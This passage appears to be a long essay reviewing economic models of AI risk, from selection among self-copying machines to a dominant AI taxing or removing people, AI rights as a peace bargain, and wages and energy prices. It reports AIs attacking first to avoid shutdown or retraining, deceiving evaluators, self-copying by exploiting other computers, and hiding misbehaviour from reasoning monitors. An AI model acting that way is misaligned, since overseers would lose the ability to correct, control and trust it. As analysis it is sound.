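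Buyers could also check that a machine's software is identical to an approved version. Ely and Szentes argue that people may be unable to predict what an AI will do even when they have its code. But this check doesn't require understanding the code, and computers already do such comparisons with little computation. The check fails if the software is supposed to change in every generation, because there is no fixed original to compare it with.

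*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, welcomed an earlier version of the paper because "we finally have a model of some of these claims", and suggested three changes. One was to drop constant returns to scale, under which doubling all inputs doubles output, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Rising costs would most restrain machines that make many extra copies. They would barely affect a deviant that makes 1 per cent more copies than its neighbours, unless they rose very steeply at exactly that point.

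Cowen also proposed richer contracts between people and machines, instead of destroying any deviant they detect. Contracts can influence only machines that respond to rewards, and an AI in this model is a fixed rule with nothing to gain. The proposal would suit machines that pursue goals, which are closer to Bostrom's. Cowen's last suggestion was to consider deviants that reproduce at the expense of other machines. That might spare people if the machines competed for something people didn't need, but in Ely and Szentes's economy they all use the same electricity.

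### Copying and redesign

Deviants can spread only if copying sometimes introduces a deviation but is accurate enough for offspring to inherit it. Ely and Szentes assume that each machine installs an exact copy of its own software in its offspring, and suggest that occasional coding errors produce the first deviants.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested how well language models can both reproduce and evolve. A model that copies the file containing its parameters reproduces perfectly and so cannot evolve. To allow for mutation, Hintze used a short computer program that trains a small model to write out the program's own text. The written copy is then run to train the next model, and random errors in the copy act as mutations. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies. All the others were broken, including one that saved its successor under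 a garbled file name. A harmless mutation was passed to later generations only after Hintze added comments, which are text that the computer ignores when it runs the program.

These results suggest that a random error is unlikely to turn h = 1 into h = 1.01. An error in code would more probably stop the machine from working. Selection also tends to lower mutation rates, and software can lower its own rate to zero. Hintze's models were tiny, and it is currently too expensive and technically difficult for a large language model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

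Deviations are more likely to come from redesign than from accident. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each design gets. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so an advantage can disappear in a single generation. Without further assumptions, the AIs' average success at reproducing could fall towards zero.

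Harris then adds the conditions that success has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Under these conditions, the population converges on the most successful type it can reach. Ely and Szentes's argument therefore does not require exact copying every time, but something close to it has to happen often enough for a successful design to last.

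People control reproduction in Harris's model, but they can still select for the wrong thing. If an AI gets computing power for its real ability and extra computing power for deceiving human evaluators, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Ely and Szentes's example shows that this remedy has a limit, because the number of copies is an objective measure and a deviant can still go undetected within the measurement error.

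Deliberate redesign could also change machines much faster than random errors would. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares natural selection with a process in which AIs generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. The second process adapts faster when the AIs learn well enough. If the test measures the wrong thing, however, more searching only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection by real results can eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly. A thousand generations of random errors is a poor guide to how long people would have to respond to machines that redesign themselves.

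### Selection or breeding?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs over people. As *AI and Evolution* summarises his reasoning, AI systems vary, people copy some more than others, and later systems come to resemble the most copied ones, just as firms imitate successful competitors. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that deceive and gain power. Ely and Szentes distinguish their model from this argument because their machines work for people rather than competing with them directly, and the harm comes from how the machines divide what they make.

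In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that an intelligent planner can direct selection, and that the more it does so, the less selection resembles the process that gave animals their drives for survival and dominance. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people breed the more docile animals. They accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

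The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises in an open environment. They are less reassured by breeding, because developers select AIs for intelligence, which might make them harder to control, whereas farmers selected animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which did not. They also warn that any imperfect control will favour whatever can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

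Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. He also rejects the claim that reproduction escapes human control once many users can copy and modify a model. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, but they still chose which plants to reproduce. Users who want an AI for fraud would be selecting for a harmful trait, but the trait would serve the users' own purpose.

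Ely and Szentes's economy bears on this disagreement because people act as breeders in it. They control the electricity, buy every machine and may refuse any they distrust, yet self-promoting machines can still spread. The surviving deviants are those that look normal to the monitors, much as Müller and colleagues would predict. But unlike the breeders Boudry and Friederich have in mind, these people care only about profit, and at a machine price of 1 they lose nothing by running a deviant, whereas a dog breeder cares whether the dog bites. Whether domestication works for AI therefore depends on whom a bad trait harms as well as on who controls reproduction.

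The chess example gives Boudry little support here, because a chess program has no influence on how the next one is built, and people can check nearly everything that matters about it from its moves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics.

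They also disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. To evolve, such systems would also need heritable variation, as Hintze's argument about exact copies implies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to assess whether a whole deployed system can evolve, as well as whether the model inside it is capable or deceptive.

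Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs, but doubts that an accidental release would end the world, because antivirus companies have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. The antivirus comparison holds only if defenders' tools improve as quickly as the AIs. The parasite comparison may depend on parasites needing their hosts, and machines that could run their own power stations would not need people in the same way.

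### When selection favours helpful machines

This dependence is central to a rival model from the economists Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, selection can favour AIs that spend some of their resources on helping people. These AIs must get a benefit that the others don't, because a richer or larger human population supports all AIs, including those that contributed nothing.

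Lo and Zhao attribute that advantage to shared failures. Copies of one model have the same parameters and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault or power cut can disable them all. If people then prefer to restore copies that have been helpful, helping works as insurance. A family of AIs does best when some of its copies help people and the rest devote everything to reproduction.

Let *p* be the probability of a shared failure in each generation, *c* the share of its resources that a helpful copy gives up, and *s* the accuracy with which people restore helpful copies and not selfish ones. If people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

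p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative and one if it exceeds one. Here *k* is the AIs' capacity to restore themselves, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore them. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second reflects selfish copies that people restore by mistake, and the third reflects copies that need no help from people.

Suppose *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05. If people target perfectly and the AIs cannot restore themselves, selection favours a 40 per cent share of helpful behaviour. If people target correctly 90 per cent of the time, the share falls to about 28 per cent. If the AIs can also restore themselves a fifth as well as people can (*k* = 0.2), it falls to about 3 per cent, and it reaches zero once *k* passes roughly 0.23. If people's accuracy is below about 78 per cent, the share is zero even when the AIs cannot restore themselves.

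Rewards in normal times work better than rescue alone. With 90 per cent accuracy, people could make helping worthwhile for every copy by paying a reward equal to 6.25 per cent of a copy's normal earnings. On average, a helpful copy would then receive 5 per cent more than a selfish one, which exactly covers the cost of helping, and it would still be more likely to be rescued after a failure.

Lo and Zhao's model has a different form of the market failure in Ely and Szentes's economy. Checking which AIs were helpful takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who leave the checking to others do better. Lo and Zhao find that selection among people can therefore eliminate the targeting that keeps AIs helpful. The incentive for AIs to be helpful can also weaken as their number grows, because people's limited capacity for restoration is divided among more of them. *Why firms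 would deploy systems they cannot check* discusses a similar burden of checking inside a company.

Even where selection favours some helpfulness, it may not favour enough for people to survive. The outcome depends heavily on whether AIs can recover from failures without human help. If they can't, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so their numbers fall after each failure and they do less harm. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such AIs cannot drive the human population to zero. This limit does not apply to AIs that can maintain and reproduce themselves.

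Nobody has measured the quantities in this model, and "helpful" covers any service that uses some of an AI's resources. The model's main advantage over Ely and Szentes's is that the size of the human population and people's willingness to check machines can also change over time. Lo and Zhao also find that when people judge imperfectly, a weak penalty leaves selfishness profitable, while a very strong one can make looking helpful or evading control more profitable than helping. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

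## Whether a dominant AI would tax people or destroy them

In Lo and Zhao's model, people are safest while AIs cannot recover from failures without them. A stronger AI might still need people for the goods they make. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson, models how much an AI would take from people if it were stronger than they are, wanted their resources and cared nothing for them. Thompson usually concludes that it would take less than everything, because a ruler who takes everything from his subjects one year has little left to take the next. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) shared the paper as a rare serious model of "pending AI doom", although most of the paper explains why doom might not happen.

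### Punishment and flight

Thompson's AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from people. Suppose that a theft would lower people's welfare by 10 units, while retaking the zinc and punishing the AI, perhaps by cutting its electricity, would lower it by 4. They would punish a theft, so the AI, foreseeing this, buys the zinc. If punishment would instead lower their welfare by 15 units, they would put up with the theft, so the AI steals. The AI has the same goal in both cases and gets zinc in whichever way uses fewer of its resources.

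Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. What may still restrain it is rivalry with other AIs. Each controls its own territory, and people can move some of their zinc production from one to another. Suppose an AI gets 100 units by stealing everything once, but only 20 a year after people have moved away. If it skims a smaller amount and people stay, it gets 60 every year. Let δ be the value the AI places today on one unit received next year. It skims if

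60/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 0.5.

The restraint works only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival AI takes less, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. The restraint disappears if the AIs collude. It also disappears if several AIs can rob the same people, because each then has a reason to take everything before the others do.

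### The stationary bandit

The next restraint works even when people cannot leave. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) tries to explain why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who robbed them and left. He argues that a roving bandit takes all he can, so his victims have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a regular share instead, which gives his victims a reason to work and leaves him with more. Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not to a wolf, though a rancher keeps cattle only while they are profitable.

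Suppose people produce 1 − *t* when the AI takes a share *t* of their output. The AI's revenue is *t*(1 − *t*), which is highest when 1 − 2*t* = 0, or *t* = 1/2.

| Tax rate | Output | AI's revenue | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the AI's preferred tax rate, output falls by half and people keep half of what remains. They lose three-quarters of their original income, while the AI gains an amount equal to only a quarter of it. Thompson counts this as avoiding catastrophe, but a loss that large under a ruler nobody can remove might still qualify as an existential catastrophe.

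The AI would also have a reason to help its subjects. At a tax rate of one half, it receives half of any increase in output, so it would spend a unit on medicine or power lines whenever that raised output by at least two units.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a ruling majority takes less than an autocrat because its members also earn income in the market. If they earn a large enough share of that income, they take nothing for themselves. The same reasoning applies to a partly aligned AI. Suppose it values people's after-tax income at a fraction *m* of its own revenue, so that it maximises

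*t*(1 − *t*) + *m*(1 − *t*)².

The best tax rate is then (1 − 2*m*)/(2 − 2*m*). With *m* = 1/4, the rate falls to one third and people keep 0.44 instead of 0.25. With *m* = 1/2, the AI cares half as much about people's income as about its own, and it doesn't tax them at all. In this example, that leaves people as well off as they would be if the AI cared only about their income.

### How patient the AI has to be

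A stationary bandit will tax people rather than take everything only if it cares enough about future revenue. Suppose people have produced 0.5, expecting a 50 per cent tax. The AI could take all of it, and they would produce nothing afterwards, or it could take 0.25 every year. Taxing is at least as good if 0.25/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.5, so δ must again be at least 0.5. If the AI could also seize buildings and machines worth another 2.5, δ would have to be at least 0.92. Olson observed that rulers who expect a short reign confiscate property for this reason, and that subjects therefore have good reason to wish their king a long life.

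Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. He warns that if developers make AIs short-sighted to keep them from seeking power, any that become powerful anyway may be more destructive. But even a long-lived AI would have the same reason to plunder as an insecure king if it feared a rival or a human uprising.

A dominant AI's choice between taxing and seizing also depends on its investment opportunities. If it could put seized goods into factories that grew by 20 per cent a year, a unit next year would be worth only 0.83 units today, however long it expected to survive. At that discount, it would seize everything in the example with buildings and machines.

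Thompson also suggests that the AI might commit itself to a fixed tax so that people would invest more. Olson doubted such promises from absolute rulers, because no court can enforce them. He found no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

### Withholding goods from an AI with no long-term stake

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many other AIs have claims on the same zinc. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People move first. They could make a large surplus, but the AI would steal it, so they make only enough to live on. That isn't worth stealing, so an AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance.

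Suppose the trade is worth 50 units to the AI when the zinc arrives, while ignoring people and working on something else is worth 40 now. The AI pays in advance if a unit on delivery is worth at least 0.8 units to it today. People don't have to organise a strike, because no individual gains by making goods that the AI will steal.

When the AI pays in advance, people receive the highest payoff in the model, the same as when they can enforce the law and higher than under taxation. This contradicts Thompson's description of their welfare as worse in each successive case. People do better when paid in advance than under taxation because Thompson lets them decide how much to produce, which he doesn't do under the tax-collecting monopolist.

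This restraint also depends on the AI being unable to force people to work. Thompson discusses enslavement only for an AI with a long-term stake. He argues that such an AI would feed, treat and educate its workers if that increased what it could extract from them. But an AI that could enslave people would not need to pay them in advance.

### When people's resources are worth more than their work

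Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. However, it could also happen another way. Once people cannot punish the AI, every other restraint on it depends on its wanting what they will produce in future, and it could want the land they occupy, the energy they use and the matter they are made of more.

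Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if left alone. Under the tax that is best for the AI, they produce 50 and the AI takes 25 of those. Let *v* be what the AI's own machines could produce each year with the resources people use. If removing people costs nothing, the AI spares them only while *v* is below 25.

The AI's machines therefore need to be only slightly more than a quarter as productive as people would be without the tax. With *v* = 26, the AI would destroy an economy capable of producing 100 units and replace it with one producing 26, because it would keep all 26. A harsher AI would keep people for longer. If it could force them to produce all 100 units and leave them 20 to live on, it would receive 80 and would spare them until *v* reached 80.

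Removing people might cause a destructive war. Suppose it would cost the AI 100 units once, or four years' tax revenue. Removal then pays if

(*v* − 25)/(1 − δ) > 100.

The AI removes people once *v* exceeds 35 if δ = 0.9, and once *v* exceeds 26 if δ = 0.99. Patience protects people from plunder, but here it makes their removal more likely, because a patient AI is more willing to accept a one-off loss for a permanent gain.

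The AI could also spare some people and not others. Imagine ten regions that yield 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 units in tax. Each uses resources from which the AI could produce 22 units itself. The AI clears the four regions that yield less than 22 and taxes the other six. If better machines let it produce 42 units from the same resources, it keeps only two regions. Within those, it would have no direct reason to support people who could not work, though it might do so if neglecting them made their relatives work less.

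Full automation reduces what human work is worth to the AI, which can make the same goods more cheaply, and increases what the AI can do with people's resources. If people's work lost nine-tenths of its value to the AI, the tax in the original example would bring in 2.5 units instead of 25, and even a modest use for the land would be worth more than the tax. Olson noted that hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to cover the cost of guarding them. Ruling over people became profitable with farming and could become unprofitable again with automation.

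Thompson replies that, because of comparative advantage, the AI would leave routine work to people and save its computing power for harder problems. Human work would then have some value, but not necessarily more than the resources people use. Thompson also argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit its pollution. But a paperclip AI that needed no workers would still have a use for land and metal, and people could offer it nothing that it could not take or make for itself.

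In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain that whether a dominant AI would tax people or destroy them depends largely on which resource is scarcest. An AI short of specialised chips could gain by hiring people, who don't need those chips to live. An AI short of energy would have a reason to seize the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end such a shortage by developing fusion power. But a paperclip AI could always use more energy, so the shortage might return once it had built enough machines to use the new supply.

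### A game of attack and trade

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, are mainly concerned with an earlier stage, when people and AIs can still seriously hurt each other. The law now treats an AI as its owner's property. An owner has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals only partly match the owner's, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

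| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

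A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose that under this right, people get 3,500 from exploiting a peaceful AI, and the AI gets 1,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. This works only if the two sides have more than 4,000 to divide, so no version of the right could satisfy both if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. It would also be dangerous for people to stop exploiting the AI, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them.

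Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since the winner could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine formula in exchange for computing time. If each trade gives each side 3 units, 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would.

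That calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but if the discount is large enough, no number of trades would be enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ now applies from one trade to the next, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough. With one trade a day, a unit received next year would have to be worth at least 0.8 units today, which is much more plausible. Peace therefore depends on how often the two sides trade and how large each trade is relative to what an attacker could seize.

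Salib and Goldstein also assume that an attacker ends up with the same total payoff however much it has already earned from trade. In their three-round example, each side has 8 units after two rounds. A third trade would bring that to 12, while a successful attack would leave the attacker with 10. If the attacker could keep its earlier earnings and add 10, it would have 18 and would attack. The incentive to attack is weaker in a game with no known last round, but an AI that expected people to become useless to it by some date would face a last round.

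### Whether the peace would last

Even with these rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. When peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only if it thinks people are at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. When trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while people can still force AIs to work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would show that they mean to cooperate.

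They support their case with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases, neither group was about to become many times stronger than the other or to stop needing what the other produced.

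A change in relative strength could start a war even if both sides preferred peace. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. If there are 100 units, each side can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. But if the AI will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year, it could then expect 72 units from fighting and would accept no bargain that left people more than 28. People would do better to fight now unless the AI could commit to leaving them at least 40.

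Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems of this kind are especially likely between people and AIs. Each side would also find it hard to judge the other's strength. If war did break out, they would struggle to agree on limits, because an AI may have no cities or civilians that people could offer to spare in return for the AI sparing theirs.

Property rights could themselves cause the dangerous change in strength, since an AI could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid both, at least without human oversight, and would deny AIs a right to privacy or to make unlimited copies of themselves. Property rights would help people enforce these restrictions, because an AI with property can be fined. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI took over, which would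 hurt the AI more than it would hurt people.

These measures work only while people can still make an attack damaging to the AI. Salib and Goldstein write that if an AI could easily overpower humanity, giving it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." In Thompson's model, such an AI might prefer to tax people instead, but only while the tax brought in more than taking their resources would.

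Individual companies may also undermine the bargain. A company that replaces a misaligned AI keeps the benefit of a more obedient one, while everyone bears the risk that the old AI will fight back. Salib and Goldstein's game leaves out this externality because it treats humanity as a single player. Salib and Goldstein want the law to grant AIs the rights partly because companies are unlikely to do so.

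Some critics worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that the law already limits rights to protect other people, and that an off-switch would be lawful with fair procedures. The strategic problem is harder to solve, because an AI that people can switch off at any time has less reason to trust them. Clear rules about when people could use the switch would help, provided the AI believed they would follow those rules.

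*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should have an inalienable right to own their parameters and the computing power they need to exist. It argues that a superintelligence would have reason to remain loyal to such an agreement partly because the agreement would also protect AIs from each other. This reason would appeal to an AI with rivals of similar strength, but not to one that had already defeated its rivals.

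## Whether trade and prices would protect people

Gans expected a paperclip AI to get its resources through voluntary trade, and inferred that it could not make people worse off. People can refuse trades that would hurt them, but they can still be hurt by trades between others. If a rich AI starts buying fuel and drives up the price, someone who buys fuel with wages can lose, even though both the AI and the seller gain.

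### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists who expect people to keep earning a living usually rely on comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would. Even a producer who is worse at making everything has a comparative advantage in something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the principle would not protect people from a superintelligence. He illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

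| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, alone | Hours for 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make ten hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and swaps 15 of the hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries end up with 30 of each and both save time.

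Now suppose Sylvanians need 30 of each to survive and can work only 40 hours. Alone, they make 24 of each. If they trade at the same rate as before, they get nearly 27 of each, which is a gain but still too little to keep them from starving.

Trade theory predicts that both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that the terms will give either side enough to live on. The economist Anton Korinek made this point about AI in an interview, *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022).

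### The dispute over wages

The best-known optimistic argument is by the economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith assumes that AI will be better than people at every job, but that the world will always have a limited amount of computing power, which human brains do not use. For example, in one hour a certain amount of computing power might produce $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 worth of care. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, they produce $2,200 worth between them. Using the AI as the doctor would mean giving up $2,000 worth of engineering for $1,000 worth of care.

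Many readers replied that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that a richer society will also find more valuable uses for it, so using it for a job that people could do will always mean giving up something else. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that any kind of work will be left to people alone. Restrepo points out that if only people did some essential job, that job would limit the economy's growth even as the output of everything else grew with computing power, so AI would take on essential jobs too. Ricardo's principle allows this because it requires only one of two trading partners to specialise. A large enough partner makes both goods and sets their relative price.

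Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI, even though the cost of computing limits them and labour's share of income falls towards zero. The model assumes that computing power, and any energy it requires, grows without limit. If the energy supply stops growing, workers' tiny share of income may no longer buy enough energy.

Critics often cite horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived even though they too had a comparative advantage in something. Yudkowsky argues that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that every worker continues to exist, but feeding a horse enough to keep it alive is not always profitable. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one or wages above any particular level.

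In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok disputes the comparison. He gives two reasons. People are imperfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and trade with it, and they will own the wealth it creates and spend it on human pursuits. The second reason holds if AI remains a tool, but a paperclip AI that kept its own earnings would spend them on paperclips.

Smith also notes that horses lost out in the competition for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them, even though their feed became cheaper over time. People and AI would compete for energy, and AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until others could not afford food. One of his historical parallels is the growing of cash crops for distant buyers, which may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In a 2026 repost with clarifications, he stresses that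 he had called well-paid work possible, not guaranteed, and describes the post as an argument for limiting the energy and land that data centres use.

Smith and his critics therefore agree that comparative advantage alone does not guarantee a living wage. They disagree about what will limit AI. Smith thinks chips may run short before energy does, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. He also expects governments to intervene before people starve. A chip shortage would protect people only until AI overcame it, and a paperclip AI would have a strong incentive to do so.

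Yudkowsky's own argument also has a gap, because it assumes that the Sun's light would belong to the AI. Earth receives about one part in two billion of that light. For an AI that had enclosed the Sun, letting this share through would be proportionally as small a loss as giving away 77 dollars would be for the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Yudkowsky argues that neither would do it for nothing, and that people could pay for the light only with something the AI could not get more cheaply elsewhere. But if people owned the light and the AI respected property, the AI would have to buy it from them.

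### An AI among the consumers

Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that after about 20 years of serious discussion of existential risk from AI, "there isn't a single model done". *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post that responds to him, starts from a textbook exchange economy with *n* consumers and *m* goods. Each consumer begins with some of every good and always wants more. Nobody produces anything, and prices adjust until every market clears. The post then makes one consumer a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others before trading starts and take their goods.

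The post proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof is simple and doesn't involve prices, because killing everyone leaves the AI with everything, and trade can't give it more. The post admits that adding the option to kill feels "almost like cheating", but argues that many sceptics deny even this incentive. A commenter asks for a version with production, in which the AI might gain more from what people make than from killing them, as in Thompson's model of an AI that taxes people.

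If the AI cannot kill people, the same economy shows how its demand affects prices. Suppose there are 100 units of energy and 100 of metal, and people need 20 units of energy to live. People spend half their income on each good. The AI does the same at first, then spends 90 per cent of its income on energy. In the table, the AI owns whatever people do not.

| What people own | AI's spending on energy | Price of energy, in metal | Energy people use | Metal people use |
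|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 energy, 10 metal | 50% | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 energy, 10 metal | 90% | 1.9 | 48 | 89 |
| 10 energy, 90 metal | 50% | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 energy, 90 metal | 90% | 3.9 | 17 | 64 |

If people own most of the energy, the AI's new demand makes them richer, and they use slightly less energy and much more metal. If they own mostly metal, they lose two-thirds of their energy and fall below the 20 units they need. Even if they gave up metal and spent their whole income on energy, they would raise its price to 11 and get only about 18 units.

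In both cases, the AI takes nothing, so people lose no energy to theft. In the second case, they also do better than if they refused to trade, which would leave them with 10 units of energy. Gans's inference is correct by that standard, but it fails if we compare the outcome with the 50 units people had before the AI's demand changed.

### When wages no longer buy enough energy

The exchange model leaves out work, but most people own little energy and live by selling their work. Suppose people and machines together collect 100 units of energy a year, the most that nature allows. The money from selling this energy pays all wages and the AI's earnings, and people and the AI spend all their income on energy. People again need 20 units.

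| Total wages | AI's earnings | AI's share of income | Price of energy | Energy people can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 50% | $2 | 50 |
| $100 | $300 | 75% | $4 | 25 |
| $100 | $400 | 80% | $5 | 20 |
| $100 | $900 | 90% | $10 | 10 |

Once the AI earns more than 80 per cent of all income, people fall below subsistence, even though nobody has robbed them or cut their wages. A pay rise would help only if it increased their share of income, because if wages and the AI's earnings both doubled, the price would double too.

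Some people may go hungry well before the AI's share reaches 80 per cent. Suppose ten people each need 2 units a year. Two of them own 10 units a year each, and the other eight live on wages from collecting the remaining 80 units. If the AI earns 90 per cent of the income from that work, the eight workers can buy 8 units between them, or half of what they need. The AI ends up with 72 units and people with 28, which would be more than enough for all ten if they shared it. A tax that took half of what the two owners have beyond their own needs would keep the workers alive.

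Economists call the workers' loss a pecuniary externality, because it comes through prices. They usually don't treat it as a market failure, because sellers gain what buyers lose and could in principle compensate them. A government could enforce that compensation by taxing human sellers, but not if the seller is another AI that nobody can tax.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) models people and machines symmetrically. Both supply work, use up output to maintain themselves and multiply, and depend on a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. More productive machines can support a larger human population, but they can also gain control of the scarce resource, either by force or legally, by being more productive or more patient than people.

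Korinek suggests paying people a regular subsistence income, or creating a "human reservation" by giving them restricted property rights. Without restrictions, people might sell their rights. Suppose a person owns the right to 2 units of energy a year forever, and energy costs 10 dollars a unit. If the person discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the right is worth 400 dollars to them, while an AI that discounts it at 2 per cent values it at 1,000. Both would accept a price of 700 dollars. If energy later rises to 100 dollars a unit, the 700 dollars will buy only three and a half years' supply.

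Smith proposes limits on data centres. If these kept the AI from using more than 75 of the 100 units and from hoarding the rest, people would have 25 units however much the AI earned. They would still have to divide those units among themselves.

### Charging an AI for the harm it does

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose an auction to make AIs pay for harm to others. They treat the paperclip problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource ignores the damage to everyone else. A tax could correct this, but the government would have to know how large the damage was. Ng and colleagues want the people and machines involved to reveal it themselves.

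They use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Everyone reports how much each possible outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays

(the others' highest possible total if that participant were absent) − (the others' total in the chosen outcome),

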